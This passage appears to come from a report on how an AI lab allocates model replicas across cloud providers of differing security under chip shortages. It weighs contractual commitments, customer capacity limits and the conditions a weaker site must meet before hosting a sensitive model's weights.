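This works if the lab moves the old model, which is less sensitive. It can run all 400 replicas of the new model at AWS and Google Cloud, use their other 300 places for the old model, and run the remaining 300 replicas of the old model elsewhere, so that all 1,000 places are in use. When chips are short at the better providers, the lab should move less sensitive work out before it considers sending the sensitive model to a weaker site. This takes some planning, because each model needs a version for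 the chips at its new location.

Now suppose customers switch to the new model and need 800 replicas of it and only 200 of the old one. The more secure providers can hold only 700, so the lab is 100 replicas short, while 100 places at the other three providers are unused. The lab can make customers wait, improve security at one of the weaker sites, or send the new model there anyway.

Customers' complaints make waiting difficult. The industry analyst Nick Patience reported a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Plan allowances are partly a pricing decision, so not all of this reflects a shortage of chips.

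The lab also has to pay some providers for capacity even if it doesn't use it. By Sean's figures, Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft average about $560 million a month. A security team that wanted to keep a new model off Azure would have to find other work for the Azure machines or justify paying for them while they sat idle.

A lab can't avoid this just by reserving more capacity at its preferred providers, because that capacity may arrive late or not at all. Patience noted that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the GPU cloud Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another provider, Nscale, depends on funding not yet secured.

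A lab can also lose capacity it already has. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that if either side gives notice as soon as the contracts allow, Anthropic would have to leave SpaceX's machines by early April 2027 under one agreement and by the end of May under the other. Anthropic might then have to put its models on whatever machines it could get. Its filing also lists $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or that one side can end, but only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027.

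A lab can prepare for such a shortage by setting the conditions a weaker site must meet before it can take a sensitive model. For example, the lab could require confidential computing, a key service at another provider, a cap on replicas, and a date by which the lab will delete the weights. A site that can't meet those conditions could still take over older models, freeing up chips at a stronger site.
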